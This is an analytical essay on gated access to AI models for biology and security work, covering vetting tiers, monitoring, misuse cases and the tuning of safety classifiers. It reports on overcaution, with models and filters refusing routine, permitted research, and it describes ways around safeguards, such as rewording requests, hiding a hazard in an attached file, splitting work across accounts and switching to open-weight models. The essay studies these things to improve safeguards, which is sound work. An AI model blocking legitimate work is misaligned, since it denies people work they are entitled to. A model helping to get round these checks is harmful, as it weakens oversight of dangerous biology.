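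The weak assumption is that prevention falls by only five percentage points. If the middle tier were so easy to enter that prevention fell from 50% to 25%, adding it would save lives only if *p* was below 1 in 6,250. At a risk that low, open access would save even more. The provider should therefore choose tasks for the middle tier that help many researchers but would give an attacker little. It can test that choice by having specialists try to do something dangerous with only the middle tier's permissions.

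A single tier for approved users causes a different problem when their jobs vary. Until 6 October 2026, the Cyber Verification Program had one tier for everyone. A hospital employee investigating suspicious software needs very different access from a professional who breaks into banks' computer systems with their permission. With one tier, the company has to allow the hospital employee too much or the professional too little.

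### Too many tiers

Adding tiers lets a provider match permissions to needs more closely, but each one requires rules, reviewers and a way to handle appeals. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications in two weeks, but says high demand is causing delays. While it reviews an application, it gives the applicant any lower tier they already qualify for, which makes the delay less disruptive. This is a good reason to order tiers so that anyone who qualifies for one automatically qualifies for those below it.

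A scheme can be more complicated than its number of named tiers suggests. GPT-Rosalind has only two, but OpenAI approves API use separately, and approval for one API model doesn't cover another. The customer's organisation then has to accept the terms, activate access, and give each user the right permissions. Anthropic's security programme similarly requires a separate application to use a tier to serve clients, and another for each additional service or product.

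A large drug company can employ someone to administer tiered access, but in a laboratory of six people, the administrator is probably also one of the scientists. The NTI framework has four levels and two forms of access, but the eight combinations lead to only four sets of entry requirements, and three of the combinations require no checks. A small developer could manage these requirements if most of its tools were at the lowest levels, as Carter and Butchello expect. They warn that levels 3 and 4 would need continuing support.

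A tier can be worth splitting if the two groups would have different permissions or go through different checks. Otherwise, the split only adds paperwork. OpenAI's division between Discovery and Research meets this test because the tiers differ in models, safeguards and review.

### Approving an employer or a project

Companies find it convenient to approve organisations, because they have a legal identity and someone who can sign a contract. But the risk depends on what people are doing. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks for a research purpose that fits the applicant's institutional mission. This requirement should flag a marketing firm that wants access for virology. It can't distinguish between projects at a virology institute, where the safest and the most dangerous work both fit the mission. It may also count against a hospital that is only beginning to do research.

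Eligibility can also depend on having a contract with the developer. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI also considers their biosafety and security controls, but those controls alone don't qualify an institute that buys its AI from another company.

Approving people by employer can be both too broad and too narrow. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user, including those who never do security work. But if a scientist in the vaccine group moves to the diagnostics start-up, she loses her approval, even if she continues the same research. GPT-Rosalind approvals also don't cover outside users, so if the vaccine group works with a hospital in another country, the hospital needs its own approval or has to send its questions through the university.

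Both companies narrow the approval somewhat. OpenAI warns that a university email address doesn't extend an approval to every department or laboratory. For its two higher security tiers, Anthropic lets a customer add only members of the team named in the application. Level 4 of the NTI framework is the strictest, since anyone who wants the full model needs a specific project that requires it.

Checking every project would be excessive for a low tier. The vaccine group might start ten small analyses in a year, and most would raise no new concern. A reasonable compromise would be for the provider to approve the organisation once for routine work and ask for a short project description only when someone needs the highest tier. Partners named in that description could share the approval, wherever they work, once the provider had checked them too.

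### How long approval should last

Approving access by project also gives it a natural end, such as when a grant runs out or a vaccine enters trials. An approved employer, by contrast, may keep access long after the work that justified it has finished. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies, but an account nobody needs any more may show no such activity until someone steals it.

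The model may also change after a customer is approved. Anthropic's security tiers cover later models as well as those available when the customer applied. The customer does not have to reapply, but an approval given for one level of capability comes to cover a higher one. OpenAI avoids this by requiring separate approval for GPT-6 in the API, which adds another review. A provider could ask for a new review only when testing shows that the model has become substantially more dangerous in the area the tier covers.

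Fixed expiry dates are simpler to administer, but one that falls during an outbreak could stop the vaccine group's work when it matters most. The security programme already cuts off access abruptly in some cases. If an organisation exceeds the cap for Red Team or Specialized Access in Anthropic's developer console, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. For routine renewals, a provider could warn organisations well in advance and let existing projects continue during the review, reserving immediate suspension for suspected misuse.

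## Verifying applicants and monitoring approved users

An access tier only works if the provider can find out who is applying and notice when an approved user does something unexpected. Banks run similar checks under "know your customer" rules, confirming a customer's identity before opening an account and then watching the account for signs of money laundering. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes adapting these checks to biological AI tools.

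### Checking people instead of content

Feldman and colleagues argue that nobody can yet reliably judge whether biological content is harmful. Software can compare a newly designed protein with proteins from known pathogens, but it will miss a harmful design that resembles nothing known. No method can reliably tell from a sequence alone whether it would cause disease, and people can evade keyword filters. The provider should therefore ask whether it has reason to trust the user, a question it can at least investigate.

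Their scheme has three tiers, and every user goes through all of them. First, researchers apply through their institution, which confirms their identity, vouches for the proposed work and checks that they aren't on government sanctions lists. The provider chooses which institutions to trust and sets stricter requirements for more dangerous tools.

Next, software screens the tool's output. If a flu vaccine researcher generates something that resembles a viral protein, a reviewer can confirm that it fits the declared project and let the work continue. The same output from someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria would get a closer look. Finally, the provider watches for patterns over time, such as repeated flags, and a person reviews the evidence before anyone loses access.

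The screening step has the same weaknesses that Feldman and colleagues find in other content checks. A false alarm does less damage in their scheme, because it leads to a question instead of a refusal, but the software will still miss some dangerous designs. Their argument also fits protein-design tools better than chatbots, because people who ask a chatbot for help with an experiment often describe it in words, which gives a reviewer more to judge.

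The Federal Select Agent Program already applies a similar arrangement to American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. Federal law lists the pathogens and the categories of people who may not have access to them, and the Justice Department assesses individuals. Each laboratory registers, names a responsible official and controls its own staff's access. But an AI account is harder to guard than a virus in a locked freezer because anyone with the login details can use the account from another country.

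### What applicants have to show

Anthropic publishes detailed requirements for its Cyber Verification Program. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant must describe the security work they want to do.

Applicants then have to show that they can keep their accounts safe, since a criminal would gain a lot by stealing one. For Defense Access, the lowest tier, an organisation needs multi-factor authentication and must replace its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will also need login methods that resist phishing. Red Team Access, for authorised test attacks, adds background checks, controls on outgoing network traffic, and devices that the organisation controls. Specialized Access, for tests on critical systems, also requires single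 sign-on and malware protection.

Red Team applicants must supply evidence about their work as well:

| Applicant | What it must provide |
|---|---|
| A company's own testing team | Proof of a security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme at least a year old; details of the team; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test; and certificates, published work or a redacted test report |
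| An established testing firm | One public credential, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw in the international CVE catalogue |
| A smaller firm without such a credential | Registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates, and a recent contract, test report or client reference |
| A government testing team | Details of the team, confirmation that someone with authority approves each test, and certificates, published work or a redacted test report |

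Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, but it sets no target for Specialized Access. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Approved users can lose access, at Anthropic's sole discretion, for breaking its policies or for serving clients without separate approval.

For biology, OpenAI focuses more on who is responsible inside the customer's organisation. The terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and tell OpenAI if any answer on its application stops being true. It also agrees to cover what OpenAI owes third parties if someone breaks the terms using its account. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks safety requires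 it.

Some of these checks provide stronger evidence than others. A provider can compare an applicant's face with their passport photo, and Anthropic keeps a customer's workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements. But Anthropic relies on organisations to attest that they carry out background checks. An applicant's stated purpose is even harder to confirm before the work begins, which is one reason to keep monitoring users after approval.

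### Reviewing patterns of use

Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a new member, says the company will stop blocking dual-use security work by default, then discusses monitoring. A provider that blocks less has to rely more on finding misuse later.

An AI company can find some kinds of misuse only by looking at many requests together. An attacker may spread a project over several accounts so that each request looks harmless, or send hundreds of slight variations of one request until something works. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule covers most business customers that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. By default, no employee can read the records. If an automated system flags a conversation,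 a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and their access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless it has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

Even with these limits, retention is a problem for people who have promised confidentiality. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many businesses in regulated industries struggled to use models on these terms. For example, strict rules govern who may see legal papers or reports on drug safety. A company that lets another firm store its data may also have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Research laboratories have similar worries about patient records and unpublished results.

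Both companies have tried to reduce this drawback. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests without showing them to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem, and the customer can share more if it wants to appeal. Anthropic followed with a system in which customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, at their own expense. Anthropic's software searches the records for misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's staff.

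Anthropic's arrangement suits a bank worried about a stolen password or a rogue employee. It would do much less about a research institute whose managers approve of the dangerous work, because they would be reviewing warnings about themselves. OpenAI would at least know that a warning existed. But in biology, the type of problem may not reveal much, since a vaccine group and an attacker could both trigger a warning about the same virus. To tell them apart, somebody would have to read the requests, and a contract might forbid the vaccine group to share its requests.

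### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which biologists used Claude for work that could also support weapons development. The company doesn't offer its service in the regions involved, and the users had hidden their location or gone through resellers. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

| Research | Who the users appeared to be | What raised suspicion | What remained uncertain |
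|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | Virologists using a platform that served dozens of life scientists | A classifier blocked a grant application for work at a military institute | Whether the aim was better treatments or a more harmful virus |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | A researcher with a credible institution | A hidden location, an auto-generated email name and the subject itself | Whether the group had the virus samples that its data implied |
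| How pox viruses evade the immune system | A grant applicant linked to a state-associated laboratory, among a dozen or more customers of a reseller | A throwaway email address and links to banned accounts | Whether anyone would use the findings to strengthen a virus, since the stated aim was to weaken one |
| Redesigning molecules from venom | A researcher in a state-supported programme | A hidden location, and targets that included paralysis as well as pain relief | Whether the work would lead only to medicines |
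| Redesigning toxins | A researcher in a national programme | A request to keep the materials' identities vague in progress reports | Why the researcher wanted them vague |

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it does not accuse the scientists of intending harm. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

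Credential checks would have helped in some ways. The reseller in the pox virus case used an account with a random email address, which could not have passed a serious identity check. After Anthropic banned the platform in the first case, its operator returned within days and later used accounts in new names. Using new names would be much harder if each had to belong to a real person whose employer would vouch for them.

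But the researchers might well have passed verification. They appear to have had real jobs, plausible projects and, in several cases, state support, which is roughly what a provider looks for in an applicant. Comparing their requests with their declared purpose would not have helped much either, because the requests probably matched it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work, so they could have answered every question on an application form honestly while working on a weapon.

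The hidden locations are also weaker evidence of danger than they seem. Anthropic refuses service to everyone in these regions, so even a scientist with a harmless project has to break the rule to use Claude there. Breaking it is a good reason to close an account, but it doesn't distinguish a dangerous project from the ordinary science that made up most of the 35.

Anthropic concludes that providers need retained data and information about accounts and institutions, because classifiers can't identify a user's intent in highly technical work. In the two toxin and venom cases, its classifier let most of the work through by design. This supports the argument in *Know Your Scientist* that content is hard to judge, but it also shows that checking a scientist's credentials can't replace judging the content. Feldman and colleagues expect their scheme mainly to deter lone actors, and they accept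 that a state could set up a front institution and that a careful insider would be hard to detect.

For the most dangerous work, the provider also has to assess the project. It could ask why the research requires altering a virus, who outside the team has reviewed the plan, and where the results will go. This again means judging content, but a biosafety expert with a full research plan has far more information than a program that checks one sequence.

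### Who gets turned away

Missing paperwork doesn't show that an applicant is dangerous. The scientists in Anthropic's cases may have had better credentials than many of the people these programmes exclude. *BioTIER* notes that there is little guidance on controlled access for verified researchers, which leaves each company to devise its own rules.

Independent researchers have the most trouble getting access in biology, where Anthropic's plan for scientists and OpenAI's programmes both admit people only through an institution. Feldman and colleagues defend this requirement. They see little reason for someone without an institution to have tools that could design a pandemic pathogen, and most designs have no practical use until a laboratory tests them. The requirement is reasonable for the most dangerous tools, but it would also exclude a computational biologist who is between jobs and wants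 to finish an analysis from her last one.

Small organizations have trouble meeting some of the requirements. A penetration-testing company without a public credential can't apply for Red Team Access until it has been registered for a year. A consultant who works alone can't use the small-firm route because it requires two certified testers. In biology, a small laboratory may have nobody to put in charge of insider threats, and a small charity may not be able to accept OpenAI's terms on liability.

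Institutions outside the rich English-speaking countries can also have more trouble getting verified. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and wants the name on it to match the applicant's. A hospital without an online registry entry can upload a dated document, but the reviewer may not be able to read it or may not recognize the office that issued it. Names may also fail to match because officials transliterated them differently. Feldman and colleagues suggest that providers look for a biosafety committee or federally funded research, but federal funding will mostly identify American institutions.

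### Making refusals fairer

Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an outsider, such as a visiting scholar or an independent researcher. The sponsor would vet the person and the project, and any misuse would damage the sponsor's reputation. This should help researchers with good connections, but sponsors take a risk for little reward, so many institutions will turn strangers away. Feldman and colleagues think the provider can also learn something about the risk when an institution refuses to sponsor someone, but the institution may have refused only because the applicant didn't know anyone there.

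Providers could also accept checks by regional verifiers, such as a national academy of sciences or a network of public-health laboratories. A local verifier can read the records and call the hospital, and will often know whether an institute does the work it describes. But it may also favour its friends or give in to government pressure, so the provider should recheck a sample of its decisions.

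Publishing the criteria lets applicants prepare and lets outsiders identify requirements that exclude people unnecessarily. It also gives impostors some help, although an impostor who knows that Anthropic wants a client reference still has to find a client to provide one. OpenAI is less specific about its special access programme for the life sciences. It says that it considers "a range of governance and safety indicators", which gives a rejected institution little idea of what to improve.

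Some refusals will be mistakes whatever the criteria. Anthropic expects to decline some eligible applicants and offers them an appeal form, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which covers an earlier version of the cyber programme. Applicants for OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind have to follow the instructions in their decision notice. Someone who forgot a document can reapply, but an applicant whose country doesn't issue that document needs a reviewer who is allowed to accept something else. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and review times to each provider.

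That gap is serious because they also want providers to share a list of people and institutions that have lost access for misuse. A shared list would stop a banned user from moving to another company, but one company's mistake could also shut an innocent scientist out of every major model. Those listed should be able to see the reason and appeal to someone outside the company that listed them.

Vetting applicants costs money. Anthropic made the earlier version of its cyber programme free to join, but applicants still have to pay for certificates and background checks. Under the *Know Your Scientist* scheme, universities would do much of the vetting, presumably at their own expense. Some programmes subsidise research but not applicants' checks. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* gives public-health teams and other defensive projects free use of GPT-Rosalind, and Anthropic has offered credits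 for rare-disease research, with possible exemptions from its biology classifiers. Providers could add a vetting charge to large commercial contracts, which a drug company would hardly notice, and spend the money on regional verifiers and appeals. Without that help, a district hospital might never apply.

### Testing the programmes

Developers mostly test the versions of their models that the public will use, but approved users get versions with fewer safeguards. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, therefore lists evaluating the biological risks of trusted access as the first of its five priorities. Providers would carry out these evaluations, and the EU AI Office would use them to judge whether the providers had assessed and reduced the risks. GovAI says the current rules leave companies considerable discretion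 over how they evaluate these risks and what they report.

A useful evaluation would cover how applicants are vetted as well as the model. A provider could hire people to apply with invented credentials, and ask specialists how far they could get with an approved account before anyone noticed. It could also recruit legitimate small laboratories from several countries to apply, and count how many its reviewers turn away.

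## Deciding what to block for everyone else

Most people who use a general AI model will never apply to a verification programme. A student revising natural selection and a nurse trying to interpret a blood test use the same public version as an attacker, so the provider has to decide what that version will refuse. Providers can't read millions of requests by hand, so they use classifiers to make the individual decisions.

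### Setting the threshold

A classifier typically scores each request by how likely it is to be dangerous, and the provider chooses the score at which blocking starts. Suppose a question about a negative flu test scores 0.1, a question about growing flu virus for a vaccine scores 0.6, and a request to make the virus spread more easily scores 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 blocks only the last request. But if an attacker rewords that request so that it scores 0.5, the provider can catch it only by lowering the threshold to 0.5, which also blocks the vaccine question. Lowering the threshold misses fewer dangerous requests but produces more false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

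A better classifier can block more dangerous requests without blocking more harmless ones. SecureBio's *BioTIER* tested 52 models on 398 prompts that a public model should refuse and 144 harmless ones, then retested four of the models some weeks later. Between May and July 2026, the share of dangerous prompts that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered barely changed.

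Providers often start blocking requests well before the point they consider dangerous. Anthropic calls this extra range a safety margin. Requests within it are very likely harmless, but the system blocks them in case the classifier has misjudged them. How wide the margin should be depends partly on what the model can do. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it widened the margin for computer security because the new model was better at hacking, according to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

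### A million biology requests

Malicious requests are rare, so even a classifier with a low false-positive rate blocks far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a model receives a million biology requests, 10 of them malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones. The table shows the results if the classifier also blocks 5% of legitimate requests, and if it blocks only 0.75%.

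| | 5% false positives | 0.75% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 50,000 | 7,500 |
| Legitimate requests blocked for each malicious one | about 5,300 | about 790 |
| Chance that a legitimate 20-step task finishes without a block | 36% | 86% |

The last row is for a researcher who gives an AI agent a 20-step task, where each step has the same independent chance of being falsely blocked. A false-block rate that would only annoy someone asking single questions can make a model useless for this kind of work.

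A ratio of 5,300 false blocks to one malicious request stopped doesn't prove that the classifier is too strict. Suppose each false block takes ten minutes of somebody's time. Stopping one malicious request then takes about 880 hours of other people's time, or five months of one person's work. If that request had even a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack that killed 10 million people, stopping it would prevent 10 expected deaths, and most people would accept the trade. They probably wouldn't accept it if the worst plausible result were a spoiled experiment, or if the attacker could get the same answer elsewhere.

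The average ratio also understates how many legitimate requests the provider would block to catch the last few malicious ones. Suppose it could raise its catch rate from 95% to 99%, but only by letting false positives go from 0.75% back up to 5%. It would block another 42,500 legitimate requests to stop 0.4 more malicious ones, or about 106,000 for each additional malicious request stopped.

Two of these inputs are less certain than the calculation makes them look. One is the number of malicious requests, since people can disagree about what to count even after an investigation. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) covers the five cases that Anthropic published in September, but Anthropic did not accuse the scientists of intending harm. If there were 1,000 malicious requests in the million instead of 10, the stricter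 classifier would block only about 53 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

An average catch rate can also mislead, because misses tend to cluster. In the *BioTIER* tests, the four models that refused dangerous prompts most often still answered up to 83% of the prompts on one topic, which the researchers did not name. Even if the average miss rate is 5%, an attacker who finds a gap like that can get through far more often.

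### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic had to make this choice for Claude Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026. The company had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement, gives two reasons for blocking much more. Well-resourced groups might want the model's help with very risky research, and models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, the underlying model beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, even though it had no specific training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

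Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, its report on the model's safety tests, judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model, at first Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5. It expected the classifier to block many harmless requests, but said the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

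According to the launch announcement, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes sessions about coding or contracts that never mention biology. If biology came up in 3% of sessions and the classifier blocked every one of them, the average could still be below 5%.

Scientists complained almost immediately. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had switched models silently, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Anthropic had promised to tell users about every switch, but Claude Code recorded switches in a separate log instead of in the answer, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. API users whose requests were blocked got no answer unless they had enabled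 a fallback. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Silicon Canals reported.

A small test gives some idea of how broad the blocks were. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes putting 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, with 15 from each of eight subjects:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
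|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. With so few questions, the difference between the high-school biology and virology results could be due to chance, but the classifier plainly wasn't separating coursework from research.

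I think the launch decision is easier to defend than people joking about it suggest. A biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 was using what had been Anthropic's best generally available model the day before. The people who lost out were those whose work was interrupted. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) mentions harmless requests that stopped sessions in the middle of a task. Anthropic could have spared many of these people, without a better classifier, by turning on the API fallback by default and putting the notice where people would see it.

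### The August revision

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. It had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the set of rules that separates restricted content from allowed content, and described the harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on them. (In the invented example, an 85% cut is what takes the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.75%.)

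After the change, far more people could get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and doctors could use it for more clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards for Fable 5.1 in September, so professional biologists had to seek access through its vetting programme.

The announcement doesn't include the rate of missed dangerous requests before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% drop in fallbacks came from more accurate classification. Switching the old classifier off at random for 85% of requests would have cut fallbacks by the same amount. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, which is somewhat reassuring, but "generally" could mean 99% of the time or 80%.

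Anthropic disclosed more about computer security. It said at launch that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours trying to bypass the security safeguards without finding a universal method. The system cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 each have a section on how robust those safeguards are, but no matching section for the biology classifier. Anthropic has a good reason to keep examples of missed biology requests private, since they would help attackers, but publishing only the percentage missed would reveal very little.

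Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only when the content falls outside the area it meant to restrict, so stopping a vaccine researcher's virology question counts as a correct result. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, an Anthropic help page, can therefore list biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates and also advise against using the model for professional biology. In the ordinary sense, where any blocked legitimate request is a false positive, the rate for virologists must be very high.

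The same page describes two rules that make a false block more annoying. The classifier checks files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's message, so a virology paper in a folder could get an unrelated question blocked. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it refuses before the model has written anything. The charge is meant to make it expensive for organised groups to probe the safeguards, but honest researchers also pay it when their requests are wrongly refused.

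### What sets off a refusal

A classifier could have a high false-positive rate and still be good at finding danger. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) tests for both, using 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. One routine task is a request for small proteins that attach to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. One concealed-hazard task is a request for help producing an unnamed protein, and only someone who analysed the attached file would discover that it is toxic.

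The researchers ran the tasks on 16 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that lets it work as an agent. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of concealed-hazard tasks. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than concealed-hazard tasks.

Most refusals came from the provider's filter, which stopped the request before the model looked at the data. For example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused only another 4%. Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more concealed-hazard tasks (the correlation was 0.91, where 1 is perfect). Wintermute and colleagues infer that words in the request, such as "pathogen" or "immune evasion", triggered both kinds of refusal.

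The comparison somewhat disadvantages the filters, because the routine tasks were full of words like "toxin" and the researchers wrote the dangerous tasks to avoid them. The results show that a careful attacker can hide the danger in a file, while an honest scientist who names a toxin gets blocked. They don't show how often a filter would miss a clumsy attacker who says what he wants.

Letting the model examine the data might help. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok to judge whether each task was safe instead of doing it, the models correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the dangerous tasks, up from 13%. That is a small gain from a small sample. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 also refused 20% of the routine tasks when asked to judge them, on top of those the filter had already stopped.

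### Telling dangerous requests from harmless ones

A refusal rate alone is a poor measure of quality, because a model that refuses everything never misses a dangerous request. *RefusalBench*, a May 2026 audit by Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, measured how well the refusals of 18 leading models and one older open model separated dangerous requests from harmless ones. It used 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions with nearly the same wording. The target was an ordinary human protein in the first version, a protein from a serious pathogen in the second, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms in the third.

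Their main measure is Youden's *J*, a statistic also used to assess medical tests:

*J* = share of high-risk requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses every high-risk request and no harmless ones scores 1. A model that refuses both equally often scores 0, whether it refuses everything or nothing. The last column below comes from a separate set of 15 requests with an openly harmful aim.

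| Model | High-risk version refused | Harmless version refused | *J* | Openly harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.787 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 33.3% | 0.667 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.298 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.6% | 0.234 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.132 | 96% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.038 | 100% |
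| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 0.4% | −0.004 | 14.7% |

Kimi K2.6 refused more requests than any other model, but its refusals had almost nothing to do with risk. Grok 4.20 had the best *J* but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Opus 4.7 refused harmless tasks more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, with no gain on high-risk tasks, which Opus 4.6 already refused every time. The change may have made the safeguards harder to get around, but the audit didn't test that.

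The ranking depends on which requests count as dangerous. The high-risk tasks, such as designing a protein that binds to a toxin, had a legitimate research purpose, so a provider could reasonably choose to answer them. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of them at least in part, which is why its *J* is low. When Weidener and colleagues counted the openly harmful requests as the dangerous ones instead, its *J* rose to 0.922.

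*J* also gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed dangerous requests and a percentage point of false positives. At the table's rates, if the 10 malicious requests in the invented million resemble the audit's high-risk tasks, Opus 4.6 would stop all 10 along with about 333,000 legitimate requests. Grok 4.20 would stop about eight malicious requests and 30,000 legitimate ones. A provider that fears a pandemic might prefer Opus 4.6's result despite its lower *J*.

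A model's false-positive rate also depends on which requests are tested. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless protein-design tasks in this audit but only about 21% of the harmless prompts in the *BioTIER* tests, which cover more of biology. Even within protein design, Anthropic's models refused 10% of harmless requests to predict a structure and 84% of harmless requests to design an enzyme. A provider that publishes a single rate should say which users' requests it measured.

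### Where refused users go

Someone who gets a refusal can reword the question, apply for vetted access or try another model, and trying another model is often the easiest. In the *BioTIER* tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts that a public model should refuse. Adding five more models raised the number of prompts answered by at least one model only to 388. The most cautious open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused fewer than half of them. The researchers recorded only whether a model gave the substance of an answer, without checking whether it was correct or useful.

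In a small test on bede.im, open-weight models answered a question that Opus 5.5 refused. The test illustrates how easily a user can switch models, though it can't show how many do. The refusal alone cost $0.02, half the price of the cheapest complete answer. Bede Constantinides, the microbial genomics researcher who runs the blog, concludes that researchers in areas Anthropic's classifier treats as risky need a backup model for the tasks Claude won't do.

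When a legitimate user switches to another model, the provider loses some income and the user loses little. Switching can also reduce safety. Nobody is watching for misuse on an open-weight model running on a private machine, so a provider that drives away a curious but careless researcher loses the chance to notice if the work turns dangerous. Sending blocked requests to a weaker hosted model avoids some of this, because the user stays on a service the provider can monitor.

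Attackers can also switch to other models, so a provider should check which of its blocks still keep information from them. Every few months, it could ask the best open-weight models typical blocked questions, have specialists grade the answers, and narrow the classifier where those models do as well as its own.

### Signs of a badly tuned classifier

A provider can tell that its system is blocking the wrong questions without knowing how many attackers there are. If the system blocks introductory questions at least as often as specialised ones, it is probably reacting to the subject instead of the danger. School biology often uses words like "virus" and "mutation", and when a question has little context, a classifier may have no other evidence to use. The provider could find this problem in an afternoon by running a few hundred exam questions through the system before launch.

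Erratic results are another warning. Constantinides reports that Claude Opus refused questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomics of dangerous viruses. Its sensitivity also seemed to change while the model's name stayed the same. Sensitivity can fall as well as rise. When SecureBio repeated its tests in July, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts was 15 percentage points lower than in May, and Grok 4.20's was 12 points lower. Users are unlikely to complain when a classifier starts letting more through, so a provider has to run the same prompts regularly to detect the change.

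People who leave for unguarded models are harder to spot because they rarely say why they left. The provider could check whether biologists use its model less after an update while programmers use it as much as before. It could also ask a sample of blocked users what they did next.

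## Judging the claims of countries left out

A laboratory can pass every check and still be refused access because of the country it is in. That country's government may then complain on behalf of all its citizens. Individuals have a right to take part in science, but governments mostly argue about what countries owe one another. They tend to combine claims based on need, reciprocity, exposure, self-determination and shared security. These claims are worth separating because a shipment of vaccines would satisfy only some of them.

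### What each argument supports

Disease harms poor countries most. About 95% of malaria deaths, for example, are in Africa. Poor countries also have less money and fewer specialists to deal with an epidemic or a cyberattack, so the same attack can do more damage there. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 GovAI report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, makes this point about AI misuse in general.

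Need is a strong reason to help a country, but it doesn't show that the country needs a restricted capability. Most malaria research involves nothing that a provider would want to block, and many clinics are short of electricity and nurses. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues. The argument for access is much stronger when a national laboratory's scientists are ready to work on a local virus but a safeguard stops them.

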